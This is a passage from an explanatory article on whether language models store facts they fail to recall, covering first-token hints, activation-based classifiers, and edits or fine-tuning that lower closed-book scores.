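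The formula doesn't explain every result. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced half of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Its accuracy averaged 84%, while the formula predicts 75%. Some of the difference could come from partial knowledge, since a model that remembers who won can reject a score that has the other team winning.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed the share of answers these two models could produce, as Zhao, Hooi and Ng's results would suggest. But GPT 5.4 did answer yes more often, to both true and false statements.

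### What a wrong answer shows about storage

Any test for a fact that a model has stored but fails to recall has to give the model some help, and that help may let it produce the answer even if it never stored the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the correct answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with longer answers. But a first token such as "Bir" would help even a model that had never stored the tenth king's name, because few kings' names begin that way.

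To allow for this, the researchers compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had given the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens, so they had stored something about the answer, but they could rarely produce the correct first token without being given it.

Another approach reads the model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected about 1,000 answers to each of some 1,700 questions from three open models. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to predict from a model's activations whether an answer was right, then calculated

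knowledge = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

If a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones, and the correct answer ranks above three of them, the score is 75%. On average, the classifier's scores were 40% higher in relative terms than the best scores based on the model's output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In those cases the researchers had added the correct answer, so it was the only candidate the model hadn't written, which may have made it easier to pick out.

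These results affect how to read the earlier experiments, many of which treat a wrong closed-book answer as a missing fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete a biography but not answer questions about it, so they had stored facts that they couldn't recall when asked. OLMo may also have kept some of the facts it seemed to lose in Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, which lowered its closed-book TriviaQA score but hardly changed its scores on several multiple-choice subjects.

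*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned on a specialized subject. The model's TriviaQA score fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on MMLU and a medical multiple-choice test held steady or rose slightly. In both cases, the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison can't show that any particular fact survived. Running Calderon's ten questions before and after an edit would come much closer to showing that.

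The Nepal example also raises a problem for Karpathy's plan to remove most of a model's facts. A fact that looks useless by itself, such as the name of the ninth king, may let the model recall the tenth. Researchers could test this by deleting the names of the first nine kings from a model and asking it for the tenth.
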